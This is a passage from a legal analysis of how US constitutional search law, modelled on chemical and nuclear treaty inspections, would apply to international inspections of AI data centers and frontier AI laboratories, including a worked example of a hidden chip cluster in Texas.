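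Critics also object that the exception is circular. If heavy regulation removes the need for a warrant, Congress could avoid the warrant requirement by passing a strict enough inspection law. Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told senators considering the CWC that the doctrine lets agencies "bootstrap themselves out of the Fourth Amendment". He quoted Edward Tanzman, who had written in support of the treaty but found it ironic that very intrusive inspection rules could count as privacy protection. The *Patel* majority seems to have shared some of this concern, remarking that Los Angeles had wisely not argued that the challenged ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated.

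Pilon would go much further. He thinks every search needs particular facts that amount to probable cause, which would invalidate even the administrative warrants in *Camara*. The Supreme Court has accepted those warrants for almost sixty years, so the circularity objection seriously threatens only inspections without a warrant.

Business groups would probably oppose a broad reading of the exception. In its *Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a district court interpreted "closely regulated" too broadly and warns of a new threat to businesses' Fourth Amendment rights.

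A court deciding today would probably hold that frontier AI is not closely regulated. By 1996, the chemical industry was subject to four major federal environmental laws, and the Justice Department described its regulation as pervasive. The department still planned to get a warrant, except in emergencies, whenever the owner of a declared plant refused a routine inspection. Congress would be taking a much larger risk if it relied on the warrant exception for closely regulated industries to inspect AI facilities. The court's conclusion could change if Congress created a licensing system and federal inspectors visited AI developers regularly for several years.

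### A worked example

Suppose Congress passes a statute to carry out an AI agreement. The statute covers every declared data center that can supply at least 10 megawatts to AI chips, roughly the size that satellites detect reliably, and 200 sites meet this threshold. Each year the international inspectorate picks 40 of them at random and keeps the list secret. It may not inspect the same site twice in a year, and a visit may last at most three days.

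The statute also limits inspectors to counting chips, comparing serial numbers with the register, looking at the cabling and reading records of how much computation each job used. They may not examine source code, model weights, training data or customers' files. This roughly follows Lu's distinction between objective measurements, such as processing power and training time, and more invasive demands for information.

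One of the 40 companies refuses to let the inspectors in. A US official then asks a judge for an administrative warrant and swears to the following facts, which resemble those the chemical weapons statute requires.

| What the application would say | What the judge would check |
|---|---|
| The agreement and the statute are in force | Whether the officials have legal authority |
| The company declared this site at 45 megawatts | Whether the statute covers the site |
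| The inspectorate drew the site by lot and has not visited it this year | Whether the selection was neutral and within the yearly cap |
| Inspectors will enter four named server halls and read the listed records | Whether the search stays within the fixed scope |
| Named inspectors and US escorts will work from 9 to 5 on three stated days | Whether the timing is reasonable and the company can identify its visitors |

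The warrant application would not accuse the company of anything. The hardest fact to prove might be that the site was chosen at random, because an international body would carry out the draw, perhaps abroad. The inspectorate could number the sites in advance and use the results of a public lottery to choose among them. The judge could then repeat the draw using a sealed copy of the list.

Officials can preserve surprise by getting a warrant *ex parte* before the inspectors arrive, though this takes some legal work and carries a small risk of leaks. If they ask for consent first, as the Justice Department planned to do with chemical plants, and apply for a warrant only after a refusal, they might lose a few hours or a day.

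That delay matters more for inspecting workloads than for counting chips. A company would struggle to remove thousands of chips from their racks overnight without anyone noticing, so a count would be almost as useful the next day. But an operator can stop a forbidden job in minutes and may be able to alter the logs soon afterwards. The chips therefore resemble the building defects in *See*, and the workloads resemble the guns in *Biswell*. The government would find it easiest to show that warrantless inspections are necessary for workload records, which are among the records companies most want to protect. Even then, a judge might respond, as the Court did in *Patel*, that officials can guard the records until a hearing.

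If inspectors needed a warrant, a judge outside the inspectorate would confirm that nobody had singled the company out, and the company would know exactly where the inspectors could go. The requirement would also let the statute survive if the courts later decided that AI was not a closely regulated industry. These benefits are large compared with the short delay, at least for inspections that mainly count chips.

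Random selection would help the government get a warrant but make it harder to justify inspections without one. Each site in the example has a 20 percent chance of a visit in any year. About a third of the sites (0.8⁵, or 33 percent) would go five years without a visit, and their owners might stop expecting inspections. *Dewey* suggests that this is too irregular for warrantless inspections. Hersey and Ventura read *Burger* as allowing randomness only in the order of visits. To meet that standard, the inspectorate could visit all 200 sites every year and choose only the dates at random, but this would require five times as many inspections.

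A power threshold would not cover laboratories, the offices where researchers design models and write code. The statute would need a different test for them, such as whether the company has trained a model above a certain size. If only a few companies met that test, a lottery would make little sense, and inspectors could visit each laboratory at the same interval. A judge would probably examine the scope of these visits more closely, because laboratories are full of unpublished research. A warrant to search the premises would not force employees to answer questions, so inspectors would need the employees' cooperation or a subpoena to interview them.

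**Permanent supervision.** The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that periodic inspections and standardized reports are not enough for an industry this complex and fast-changing. It calls for regulators who monitor each company continuously and have extensive rights to information. Three days of inspection a year would fall far short of that. Administrative warrants also fit a permanent presence poorly, because each one authorizes a particular inspection between stated dates. To keep inspectors or sensors in a data center all year, the government would probably need either the company's consent, perhaps as a condition of a license, or a ruling that frontier AI is closely regulated. With such a ruling, it could cite the lobster-boat case to support round-the-clock monitoring.

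## How US law admits international chemical and nuclear inspectors

The United States already has a law for admitting international inspectors to private companies, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Under the Act, a company can refuse an inspection, and the government then needs a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which is more than the government's lawyers had thought the Fourth Amendment required.

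### How Congress came to require warrants

An early bill to carry out the treaty, from May 1996, let the government decide whether to seek a warrant. The law professor John Yoo criticized this in Senate testimony, published by the Federalist Society as *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). Some of the treaty's supporters wanted to limit the courts' role further. Pilon quotes Edward Tanzman's suggestion that Congress bar judges from stopping an inspection and let owners sue for damages afterwards, and objects that this would turn a right against unreasonable searches into a right to compensation.

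The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on constitutional questions, gave its view to a Senate subcommittee on September 10, 1996. It thought an administrative warrant would be enough at a declared plant, even for a challenge inspection. An undeclared site would probably fall outside the heavily regulated chemical industry, so if its owner refused entry, the government might need a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone had violated the treaty or the act.

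The office accepted that the evidence might sometimes be too weak for a criminal warrant, which would prevent the inspection. It argued that the United States would still be complying with the treaty, which allows a host government to take its constitutional obligations on searches into account when it grants access.

The U.S. Senate (1997) chose a stricter rule when it approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, with 28 conditions that bound the President. When the owner did not consent, Condition 28 required a criminal search warrant for every challenge inspection, whether or not the site was declared, and an administrative warrant for every routine inspection. The President had to certify this to Congress before the United States could join the treaty, and Clinton did so on April 25 in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

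Condition 12 states that nothing in the treaty requires or authorizes any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". The condition added little to American law after *Reid v. Covert*, but the quoted phrase made clear to other countries that the United States, not the OPCW, would decide what the Constitution forbids.

Congress wrote both warrant rules into the Implementation Act in October 1998. The act's warrant section has no exception for emergencies, although the Justice Department had assumed one.

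If the Justice Department was right in 1996, the criminal-warrant rule for declared sites was a political choice, and Congress could choose differently for AI. But the department's argument would be weaker for a data center than for a chemical plant, because it relied partly on the heavy regulation of the chemical industry, and frontier AI does not yet have a comparable record of regulation. A country that accuses a particular data center also singles it out, which neutral selection plans are supposed to prevent.

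### From the notice to the warrant

An inspection starts when the OPCW notifies the State Department, which serves as the US National Authority, the government's point of contact with the organization. Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which contains the inspection rules, bars any inspection that the National Authority has not authorized. For a routine inspection, the department must send written notice to the site's owner and the person in charge within six hours of the OPCW's notification, or as soon as possible after that. For a challenge inspection, it can give notice at any time it considers appropriate.

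The notice states the type of inspection, why the OPCW selected the site, when the inspectors will be there and who they are. For a challenge inspection, it must also include the appropriate evidence or reasons supplied by the accusing country.

The government must then ask for consent. Under the U.S. Code, the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads inspections at most private plants. According to its *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the bureau asks for consent in a letter that also offers to send staff early to help the plant prepare.

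If the company refuses, the government can apply to a federal judge. The company normally takes no part, because the proceedings are *ex parte* unless the government asks for something else. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if a sworn statement from the government shows that:

- the treaty is in force for the United States, and the site is subject to its reporting rules and routine inspections;
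- the inspection has a permitted purpose, such as checking that the plant's activities match its declaration;
- the OPCW followed the treaty's procedures in selecting the site;
- the visit would not exceed the yearly caps;
- the inspectors will search only listed areas, items and documents, between stated dates and times;
- the visit will be no longer than the treaty permits, unless the site's management agrees to more time.

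The OPCW selects sites for inspection differently depending on how dangerous their chemicals are. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1, and also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. At Schedule 1 sites, the frequency and intensity of inspections depend on the risk. For Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW considers the chemical's risk, the nature of the plant and the results of earlier visits. It selects Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants at random, typically by computer, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site.

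The caps on chemical inspections are low. Besides the limit of two routine inspections a year at any site outside Schedule 1, the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) sets a national limit of 20 a year for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants combined. An inspection of one of these plants can last at most 24 hours unless the US team extends it in consultation with the site. The limit for a Schedule 2 plant is 96 hours.

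The act's definition of a routine inspection leaves out the initial inspection of a site, so it is unclear which kind of warrant the government needs if the owner refuses an initial inspection. An AI statute should specify this, because inspectors would probably learn the most on their first visit.

For a challenge inspection, the government must give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence of probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act. It must also describe the areas and records the inspectors want to see and the samples they want to take. It is harder to say whether another country's accusation could ever meet the probable-cause standard.

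### What the inspectors may see

Inspectors may examine anything on the premises that relates to compliance, including records, papers, processes and vehicles, unless a warrant or a facility agreement sets different terms. A facility agreement, made between the US government and the OPCW for one site, lists which areas, computers, records and data are open to inspection and which are not. The company can help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them. The agreement cannot limit the company's right to refuse an inspection.

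The act then exempts several kinds of information from inspection "unless required by the Convention", including financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data, most sales data, and records kept to comply with environmental and workplace safety rules. Inspectors also may not search people entering or leaving the site, vehicles entering it, or personal cars leaving it, but the list does not exempt trucks leaving the site.

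Congress set rules for who may take part in an inspection. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not accompany the team, so neither agency can use a treaty visit to conduct its own inspection. The President can object to an individual inspector who might threaten national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision.

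The act also lets the company decide who takes a chemical sample and bars laboratories outside the United States from analyzing it. The Senate had insisted on the ban on foreign analysis in Condition 18.

### The right to refuse and the crime of obstruction

Section 6726 makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry for an inspection "authorized by this chapter", or to disrupt, delay or otherwise impede one. This seems to conflict with the right to refuse for any reason or none, but the two provisions are consistent if an inspection counts as authorized only once the government has consent or a warrant.

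A plant manager who turns inspectors away when they have no warrant is using her right to refuse, but she breaks the law if US officials return with a warrant and she locks the gate. Any other reading would make the right to refuse worthless and would again let the government prosecute people for insisting on a warrant, as cities did in *See* and *Camara*. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

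The act is less clear about a manager who consents and then changes her mind during the visit. People can generally withdraw their consent to a search, but the government might argue that she was impeding an inspection that was already lawful. A carefully drafted statute would let her withdraw consent and require the officials to seek a warrant.

On this reading, section 6726 might not cover an AI company that refused entry and deleted its workload logs before the officials came back, because no authorized inspection had begun. General federal laws against destroying evidence might apply, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring the company to preserve its records as soon as it receives notice.

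### Can foreign inspectors use federal power?

Yoo's main objection to the treaty was based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, not the Fourth Amendment. The clause requires the President to appoint federal officers with the Senate's approval, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone appointed to exercise significant authority under federal law is such an officer. Yoo argued that this description fits OPCW inspectors, who would choose sites and search them under powers that a federal statute gave them. Nobody in the American government appoints or can remove them, so voters could not hold anyone responsible if the inspectors abused those powers.

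Yoo also suggested remedies. A judge could review the OPCW's choice of site, with real power to reject it. During the search, American officials could handle the objects, read the documents and interview the staff while the foreign inspectors watched and advised. Alternatively, the President or the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the inspectors as US officers, who do not have to be citizens. But Yoo noted that an inspector who also held office in a foreign government would need permission from Congress.

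The Implementation Act adopts the first remedy and part of the second. The OPCW can propose an inspection, but the State Department must authorize it, and only a judge can overrule an owner who refuses. US officials accompany the inspectors throughout. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the leader of the American team decides whether each request for access is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection.

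Part of Yoo's objection remains, because the act authorizes the OPCW's own inspectors to do more than watch: they can inspect American plants themselves. The best answer is that they have little of the authority that makes someone an officer. They cannot issue orders or impose penalties, and they hold no American post. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court looked for a continuing position established by law as well as significant authority, and an inspector who visits for a day or two has no such position. When the owner consents, the inspectors do not need federal power to enter.

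This answer would be weaker for some AI proposals. A foreign auditor stationed permanently inside an AI company, with the power to demand records or halt a training run, would look much more like an officer. A safer design would let the auditor make requests and leave every binding decision to a US official.

Pilon agreed with Yoo but thought the remedies would ruin the treaty. If American judges could block inspections, other countries could adopt the same rule, and inspections abroad would lose their value to the United States. His prediction has not come true for routine inspections. OPCW (2025) reports 200 inspections of industrial sites worldwide in 2024. His warning is more plausible for challenge inspections, where a refusal is more likely and the warrant is harder to get.

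### Inspections so far

The United States was slow to open its plants to inspectors. The treaty took effect in April 1997, but the first inspection of an American industrial site did not take place until May 2000 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). By that year, the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries, including some at foreign subsidiaries of US companies, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release.

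American sites then received about one inspection a month, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had celebrated the hundredth by early 2009. The national cap limits how far that rate can rise. The OPCW inspected 147 Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants worldwide in 2024, so the American limit of 20 would have been less than 14 percent of the total.

No public record appears to show that the government has ever needed a warrant for an OPCW inspection. The bureau's handbook explains what happens if a company refuses but mentions no case of refusal. This matches what the Justice Department predicted in 1996, that most owners would consent because the chemical industry strongly supported the treaty. The record is therefore good evidence that inspections can work with a willing industry, but much weaker evidence of how the warrant procedure would perform if several large AI companies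 refused at once.

The criminal-warrant rule has been tested even less. No country requested a challenge inspection anywhere in 2024, and none appears ever to have done so.

### The law for nuclear inspectors

The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate, more information and wider access than it has under ordinary nuclear safeguards. In 2006, Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act to carry out the American version, which took effect in 2009.

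Congress took much of the nuclear law from the chemical one. The government must normally ask for consent, the owner can refuse for any reason or none, and a judge can then issue an administrative warrant without hearing from the owner. But the nuclear law has no separate rule requiring a criminal warrant, even when the IAEA wants to visit because it doubts an American declaration. Congress therefore did not treat Condition 28 as a model for every later agreement.

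The nuclear law also has an exception for urgent visits. When IAEA inspectors are already at a site and want to see another part of it, the protocol can require access within two hours. The government may then let them in without consent or a warrant, but only if the Fourth Amendment permits it, so a court could still require a warrant. A similar rule could help an AI inspector who finds an unlisted cable running into the next server hall.

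Both laws let the United States limit inspections to protect national security. Under the Additional Protocol, the United States can exclude the IAEA from activities of direct national security significance and from associated locations and information. Because this exclusion is part of the agreement, using it is not a breach. For chemical inspections, section 6727 of the U.S. Code lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The chemical treaty contains no matching exclusion, so a refusal could put the United States in breach.

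An AI agreement would do better to follow the nuclear example and state its exclusion openly, but the exclusion would need to be narrower. The same cluster of chips can train a commercial model one month and a military model the next. Because both countries would get the exclusion, either could move a forbidden training run into a building it calls a military site.

### Which rules would suit AI inspections

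Much of the chemical law could carry over to AI with small changes.

| Rule for chemical inspections | Would it suit AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative warrant for routine visits | Yes | A register of data centers can replace the list of chemical plants |
| Selection by risk at the most dangerous sites and by lot elsewhere | Yes | Frontier developers and ordinary data centers could have different rules |
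| Site agreements that list open and closed records | Yes | The company and the inspectors could settle disputes about logs in advance |
| US escorts, and no staff from certain regulators | Yes | Companies might fear that a visit would lead to an unrelated investigation |
| No samples analyzed abroad | With changes | Inspectors would need to study copied data on US soil and take home only agreed results |
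| Twenty visits a year to lower-risk sites | With changes | The cap would have to match the number of declared data centers |
| Consent from the person in charge of the site | With changes | The chips, the building and the model may have different owners |
| No searches of people | Doubtful | A drive that holds model weights can fit in a pocket |
| No research data | No | Most evidence about training is research data |

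The consent rule is designed for a plant where one company controls everything on site, which is often not the case in a data center. An AI statute could require consent from each party whose property or records the inspectors want to examine, and a warrant where a party refuses. Section 6712 of the chemical law also bars the government from making companies waive their constitutional rights in return for contracts or benefits. A similar provision in an AI statute would rule out one easy way of getting consent in advance.

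The exclusion of research data causes the most trouble for AI inspections. At a chemical plant, research and production are usually separate, so inspectors can compare the plant's output with its declaration without reading a chemist's notebook. An AI training run is often both research and production. Source code, training records, test results and many workload logs could therefore count as research data, as could much of what employees would say in an interview.

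If Congress copied the clause and the agreement did not override it, inspectors could still enforce a limit on the number of chips at declared sites. They would have much more trouble checking how large a training run was, whether a developer used a forbidden method, or whether a tested model was the one in use.

Under the words "unless required by the Convention", research data loses its protection when the treaty itself requires access. The negotiators of an AI agreement could therefore name the records that inspectors need, such as the start time, end time and total computation of each large job, and leave all other research data protected. The company would know in advance what it had to reveal, and a judge could copy the list into the warrant. If the agreement provided only for "necessary" access, the company and the inspectors would have to argue about each file during the inspection.

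## Whether another country's accusation can justify a search warrant

If the owner of an American site refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant and must convince a judge that it has probable cause. Another country's accusation would almost certainly not be enough by itself. The government might still get the warrant if US officials could confirm parts of the accusation, which would be easier with a large group of AI chips than with a small store of chemical weapons.

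### What the judge needs

The modern test for probable cause comes from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). An anonymous letter to police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, accused a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of selling drugs. It predicted that Sue would drive their car to Florida and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back loaded with drugs. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida. Federal agents there watched him go to a motel room registered to his wife and drive north the next morning with a woman. A judge then issued a warrant for the couple's house and car.

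The Supreme Court upheld the warrant. It told judges to consider all the circumstances and ask whether there is "a fair probability" that officers will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. Earlier decisions had required separate proof that an informant was reliable and that the informant had a sound basis for the claim. After *Gates*, strength on one of these points can make up for weakness on the other.

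In *Gates*, the Court said that the anonymous letter alone would not have established probable cause, and it relied on what the police had confirmed. Hersey and Ventura are therefore wrong to describe the letter as having established probable cause. A foreign government's accusation would often resemble that letter, because it would give some detail but the judge could not question the source.

The warrant must also describe the place to be searched and the items sought. Under *Marron v. United States* (1927), officers have no discretion over what to seize. The Fourth Amendment was written to prevent general warrants, which had let British customs officers search merchants' premises at will for smuggled goods. In a 1998 article, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law professor Rotunda argues that the treaty revives general warrants, because inspectors choose what to examine and decide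 for themselves when they need more intrusive methods. His objection is strong against an inspection without a warrant, but if a judge issues one, the inspectors can examine only what it lists, even if the treaty would let them request more.

### Why an accusation might never be enough

Hersey and Ventura think the government could probably never get a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection of a private site. Under the CWC, the accusing country does not have to prove anything, name its informant, or explain how it got its information, which would often come from spying. An American judge therefore could not assess the source's reliability, even if the US official who passed on the accusation was honest. The country also does not have to say which rooms it suspects or what inspectors should find there. They conclude that the judge would have to deny the warrant or ignore the Fourth Amendment.

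They were analyzing a bill from April 1997, not the Implementation Act that Congress passed the next year. The bill would have required a judge to issue a warrant once an official showed that the treaty was in force, that the site was subject to the inspection, that the inspectors had followed the procedures, and that the visit would be reasonable and stay within its limits. It would also have barred courts from blocking inspections. The 1998 act requires probable cause, so their criticism of the bill's low standard no longer applies. But their prediction that the government could not meet the higher standard matters more now, because the act has no easier warrant for challenge inspections.

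That prediction is too pessimistic. Hersey and Ventura themselves say the accusing country must describe the nature and circumstances of the suspected violation and supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The treaty has no test for whether this information is sufficient, but a country may send more, and has good reason to if it wants inspectors to get inside. US officials can also investigate the site themselves and describe the rooms and items precisely for the judge.

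A judge should be cautious because, as the two authors warn, an accusing country might want a company's trade secrets more than proof of a violation. This risk would be serious in AI, where the accusing country might have developers that compete with the accused company. A judge could treat such a country like any informant who stands to gain from a search and ask for independent confirmation.

### Ways to avoid the probable-cause requirement

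Supporters of the treaty looked for a lower standard. In the Defense Department study, Stockton called warrantless challenge inspections the hardest constitutional problem in the draft CWC. The study also warned that a probable-cause requirement could force foreign governments to reveal their intelligence sources. Under the American position at the time, the United States could refuse challenge inspections on constitutional grounds at undeclared sites but not at declared ones. The study therefore proposed administrative warrants for undeclared sites and close regulation, possibly with licenses, for declared ones.

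**An administrative warrant based on suspicion.** Under Stockton's proposal, officials would need a "plausible basis" for believing they would find a violation. A standard-form statement would not be enough, and the judge would consider the strength of the suspicion in deciding how far the search could go. Hersey and Ventura object that administrative warrants depend on a comprehensive plan, whereas a challenge inspection singles out one site. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the workplace-safety case, the Supreme Court also allowed these warrants when officials have specific evidence of an existing violation.

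A bigger difficulty is that officials looking for evidence of a crime need ordinary probable cause. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to fire investigators who had begun gathering evidence of arson. Congress could try to avoid the problem for AI by making a hidden cluster a civil violation, punishable only by fines, so that the government could argue it was enforcing a regulation. This is probably the most promising way to lower the standard, but Congress would have to abandon the criminal-warrant rule that the U.S. Senate set for chemical inspections. A court might also still find the evidence too weak for such an intrusive search.

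**Warrantless inspection beyond closely regulated businesses.** In 1994, David Gray proposed letting inspectors enter some businesses without a warrant even if those businesses were not closely regulated. According to Hersey and Ventura, he would have required a special government need, a reduced expectation of privacy, a balance between the two that favored the government, and rules that could substitute for a warrant. Gray thought the danger of chemical weapons itself reduced the privacy a business could expect. Hersey and Ventura call this circular, and critics make the same complaint about the existing exception for closely regulated businesses.

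Rotunda adds that even the mine operators in *Donovan v. Dewey* had more protection than the treaty offers. If an operator refused entry, the government had to sue, and a judge heard both sides before any search. A hidden AI cluster would also fit the exception badly. The operator of a secret cluster might expect inspections, but the owner of an ordinary warehouse would not, so the government would have to assume the accusation was true to justify checking it.

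Under the "special needs" doctrine, courts allow some searches without a warrant or probable cause when the government has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and those requirements would be impractical. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a school official's search of a student's purse. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), it upheld drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers. The government could argue that checking compliance with a treaty is also a special need.

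Barry Kellman, a law professor who supported the CWC, expected courts to tolerate more intrusion when an inspection's main aim was to verify compliance rather than to punish. Pilon, the Cato Institute's witness, replied that an intrusive search without a warrant violates the owner's rights whatever happens afterwards. The Supreme Court takes a middle position and considers the purpose of a search, but does not let purpose excuse every search.

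The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987) to uphold the search of a probationer's home, so Hersey and Ventura are not quite right that courts have applied it only to people and their possessions. But a company that has not been convicted of anything can expect more privacy than someone on probation. Hersey and Ventura's argument about timing is stronger. The CWC gives the host government up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach their point of entry to let them inside a challenged site, which is enough time to ask a judge for a warrant. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues allows only 24 hours, but judges can often decide warrant applications within a day.

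Rotunda also relies on *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test. One reason was that candidates could choose the test date and abstain beforehand. Rotunda thinks the CWC is just as easy to evade, because inspectors may not search private cars leaving a challenged site, and chemical weapons can fit in a car's trunk. *Chandler* concerned searches without suspicion, so it is less relevant to a challenge inspection. The comparison is also weaker for AI chips, because a large cluster is harder to move secretly. In standard eight-chip servers, 20,000 H100s fill 2,500 machines that weigh more than 300 metric tons in total.

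*Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) is a more serious obstacle. A public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The Supreme Court rejected the special-needs argument because the immediate purpose of the testing was to collect evidence for law enforcement. If Congress made hidden clusters a crime and sent FBI agents with the inspectors, as it did for chemical inspections, a court could easily reach the same conclusion.

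The main national security case is *United States v. United States District Court* (1972). The Nixon administration had wiretapped suspected domestic radicals, including a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant for surveillance of domestic threats, but did not decide whether the same rule applies to foreign powers and their agents. Some appeals courts later allowed warrantless wiretaps for foreign intelligence. Rotunda replies that the people facing treaty inspections would be US citizens at home, not foreign agents.

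Hersey and Ventura go too far when they say the government has never used this exception for a physical search. In 1993, the FBI searched the home of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow, without a warrant. Congress then brought physical searches under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a special court authorize searches if there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. That law might cover a data center secretly run by a foreign government, but not an American company that simply failed to declare its chips.

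**Emergency entry.** Hersey and Ventura note that police can enter without a warrant if someone may destroy evidence before they can get one. Police still need probable cause, so this exception doesn't help when the accusation is too weak to provide it. Officials could often guard the building instead. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), police kept a man from entering his home unaccompanied for about two hours while they got a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld this because the police already had probable cause to believe he had marijuana inside. Guards could stop trucks from removing servers, but they couldn't stop someone from deleting the logs remotely, which is another reason for a legal duty to preserve records.

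None of these approaches is a safe basis for searching an undeclared AI site. Rotunda would require a full criminal warrant for every CWC search. For routine inspections, this is stricter than *Barlow's*, the case he relies on, in which the Court accepted administrative warrants. Congress adopted essentially his rule for challenge inspections.

Pilon expected such protections to ruin the CWC, but he found that acceptable because he thought the treaty could not stop chemical weapons even with unlimited searches. His argument is weaker for AI because a large cluster is much easier to find than a small chemical weapons laboratory.

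### Intelligence that the judge cannot see

Sometimes a government has evidence but will not reveal it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has recruited a technician inside a hidden data center. Under *Gates*, the judge would want to know how the technician learned about the chips and why to believe the technician's account. Those details might reveal the technician's identity.

The United States protects its own intelligence in the same way. The U.S. Senate approved the CWC on the condition that the government follow strict rules for sharing information with the OPCW. American officials must remove anything that could betray sources and methods, and the intelligence agencies must approve each release even after this editing. The Director of Central Intelligence could waive these rules only for vital national security interests. If other countries are equally careful, their accusations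 will often lack the details needed to convince an American judge.

The US government can partly protect its own intelligence by applying for a warrant without the company present and asking the judge to seal the file. In the 1972 wiretapping case, the Supreme Court rejected the government's arguments that security matters were too complex for judges and that applying for warrants would risk leaks. Congress could send AI cases to a small group of judges who regularly handle classified material, as it did for foreign intelligence surveillance. The government would not always have to name its informant, but it would have to give the judge enough facts to assess the informant's reliability.

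A rival country might not trust the US government with its spy's identity. It could instead supply a lead that American officials can check, such as an address, a delivery date or the name of a shell company. If sales and electricity records confirmed the lead, the warrant application could rely mainly on those records, and nobody would need to identify the spy. The officials should still tell the judge that the investigation began with a foreign accusation, because the judge needs to consider the accuser's possible motives.

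This approach depends on American cooperation, because a judge cannot issue a warrant without a request. The US government might hold evidence that supports the accusation and still not request a warrant, perhaps to protect a source or an American company. If no inspection took place, the accusing country could not easily tell whether the evidence was weak or the government was unwilling.

### A hidden cluster in Texas

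Suppose a rival state alleges that a warehouse in Texas hides 20,000 AI chips that are missing from the US register. The first problem is that a criminal search warrant requires a suspected crime, and owning undeclared chips is not in itself a crime today. Even a perfect photograph of the chips would therefore not justify a warrant. Congress would first have to make it a crime to knowingly operate a cluster above a set size without declaring it.

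The wording of the offense would also affect what inspectors could see. If the suspected crime is failure to declare the chips, a warrant could cover the chips, their serial numbers, the cabling, and records of who owns and operates them. It would not normally allow inspectors to read source code or copy model weights. To do that, officials would need evidence of another offense, such as a forbidden training run, and reason to think those files contain evidence of it.

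The government could then build its case from several sources. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster would use about 20 megawatts.

| Evidence | What it would add | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The rival state's statement | An address and an alleged number of chips | How the state knows, and whether it has another motive |
| Satellite heat images | The building gives off far more heat than ordinary storage would | Whether the heat comes from AI chips, bitcoin mining or a factory |
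| Power contracts and meter readings | The site uses about 20 megawatts day and night | Which machines use the electricity |
| Shipping records | About 2,500 AI servers went to the address | Whether the servers are still there and in use |
| A whistleblower | A first-hand account of the chips and the attempt to hide them | Whether the account is honest and recent |

The accusation alone would probably not justify a warrant, and heat images would not add enough. Suppose that 50 undeclared buildings in Texas give off this much heat, and only one of them hides AI chips. Ignoring the accusation, the chance that the warehouse is that building would be 2 percent. Now suppose that meter readings rule out 40 of the other buildings, perhaps because their power use drops when electricity prices jump, as it often does at bitcoin mines. The chance rises to 10 percent. If shipping records also show large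 deliveries of AI servers to only two of the remaining ten, including this warehouse, the chance rises to 50 percent.

Courts refuse to express probable cause as a percentage, but they do not require officials to show that a crime is more likely than not. A judge would therefore probably issue the warrant once shipping records and electricity use both matched the accusation. The government would also have to show that the site was missing from the register and that someone had probably hidden it knowingly. False names on the delivery papers or a misleading description of the business in the power contract would help show that the site was hidden knowingly.

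A whistleblower could establish probable cause much faster. If an engineer signed a sworn statement that she had installed the racks last month and that her manager had told her to keep them off the register, her statement alone might be enough. An anonymous email with the same claims would need confirmation, as the letter did in *Gates*. The age of the information would matter too, though less than in a drug case, because a company is unlikely to move thousands of servers often.

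The warehouse owner's innocence would not prevent a search. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search the premises of a newspaper that they did not suspect of any crime, because they expected to find evidence there. But if several companies rented separate halls and the evidence pointed to only one, the warrant should cover only that hall and any shared areas that inspectors needed.

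Officials could collect much of this evidence before any inspector arrived. They could subpoena sales, shipping and electricity records. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States could also ask for the accuser's evidence and check it before voting on the inspection. If American officials started investigating only after the vote, they would probably have too little time.

The warrant requirement would be a much greater obstacle to finding small clusters. A hidden cluster of 20 H100s, just above the draft's threshold for declaration, would use about 20 kilowatts, little enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary office building's electricity bill, and its heat would not stand out in satellite images. Officials would have to rely mainly on sales records or a witness. A developer could exploit this by spreading many chips across small sites, but the connections between sites would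 be slower and more people would have to keep the secret.

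## What an inspected state may withhold during a challenge inspection

An inspected state controls much of what challenge inspectors see at a site. Under the CWC it must give them access, but it may hide anything unrelated to the accusation and take its own constitution into account. These rules suit a data center, where inspectors need to examine the computers, much less well than a chemical plant, where they look mainly for chemicals and can often manage without the office computers.

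### From the request to the last hour

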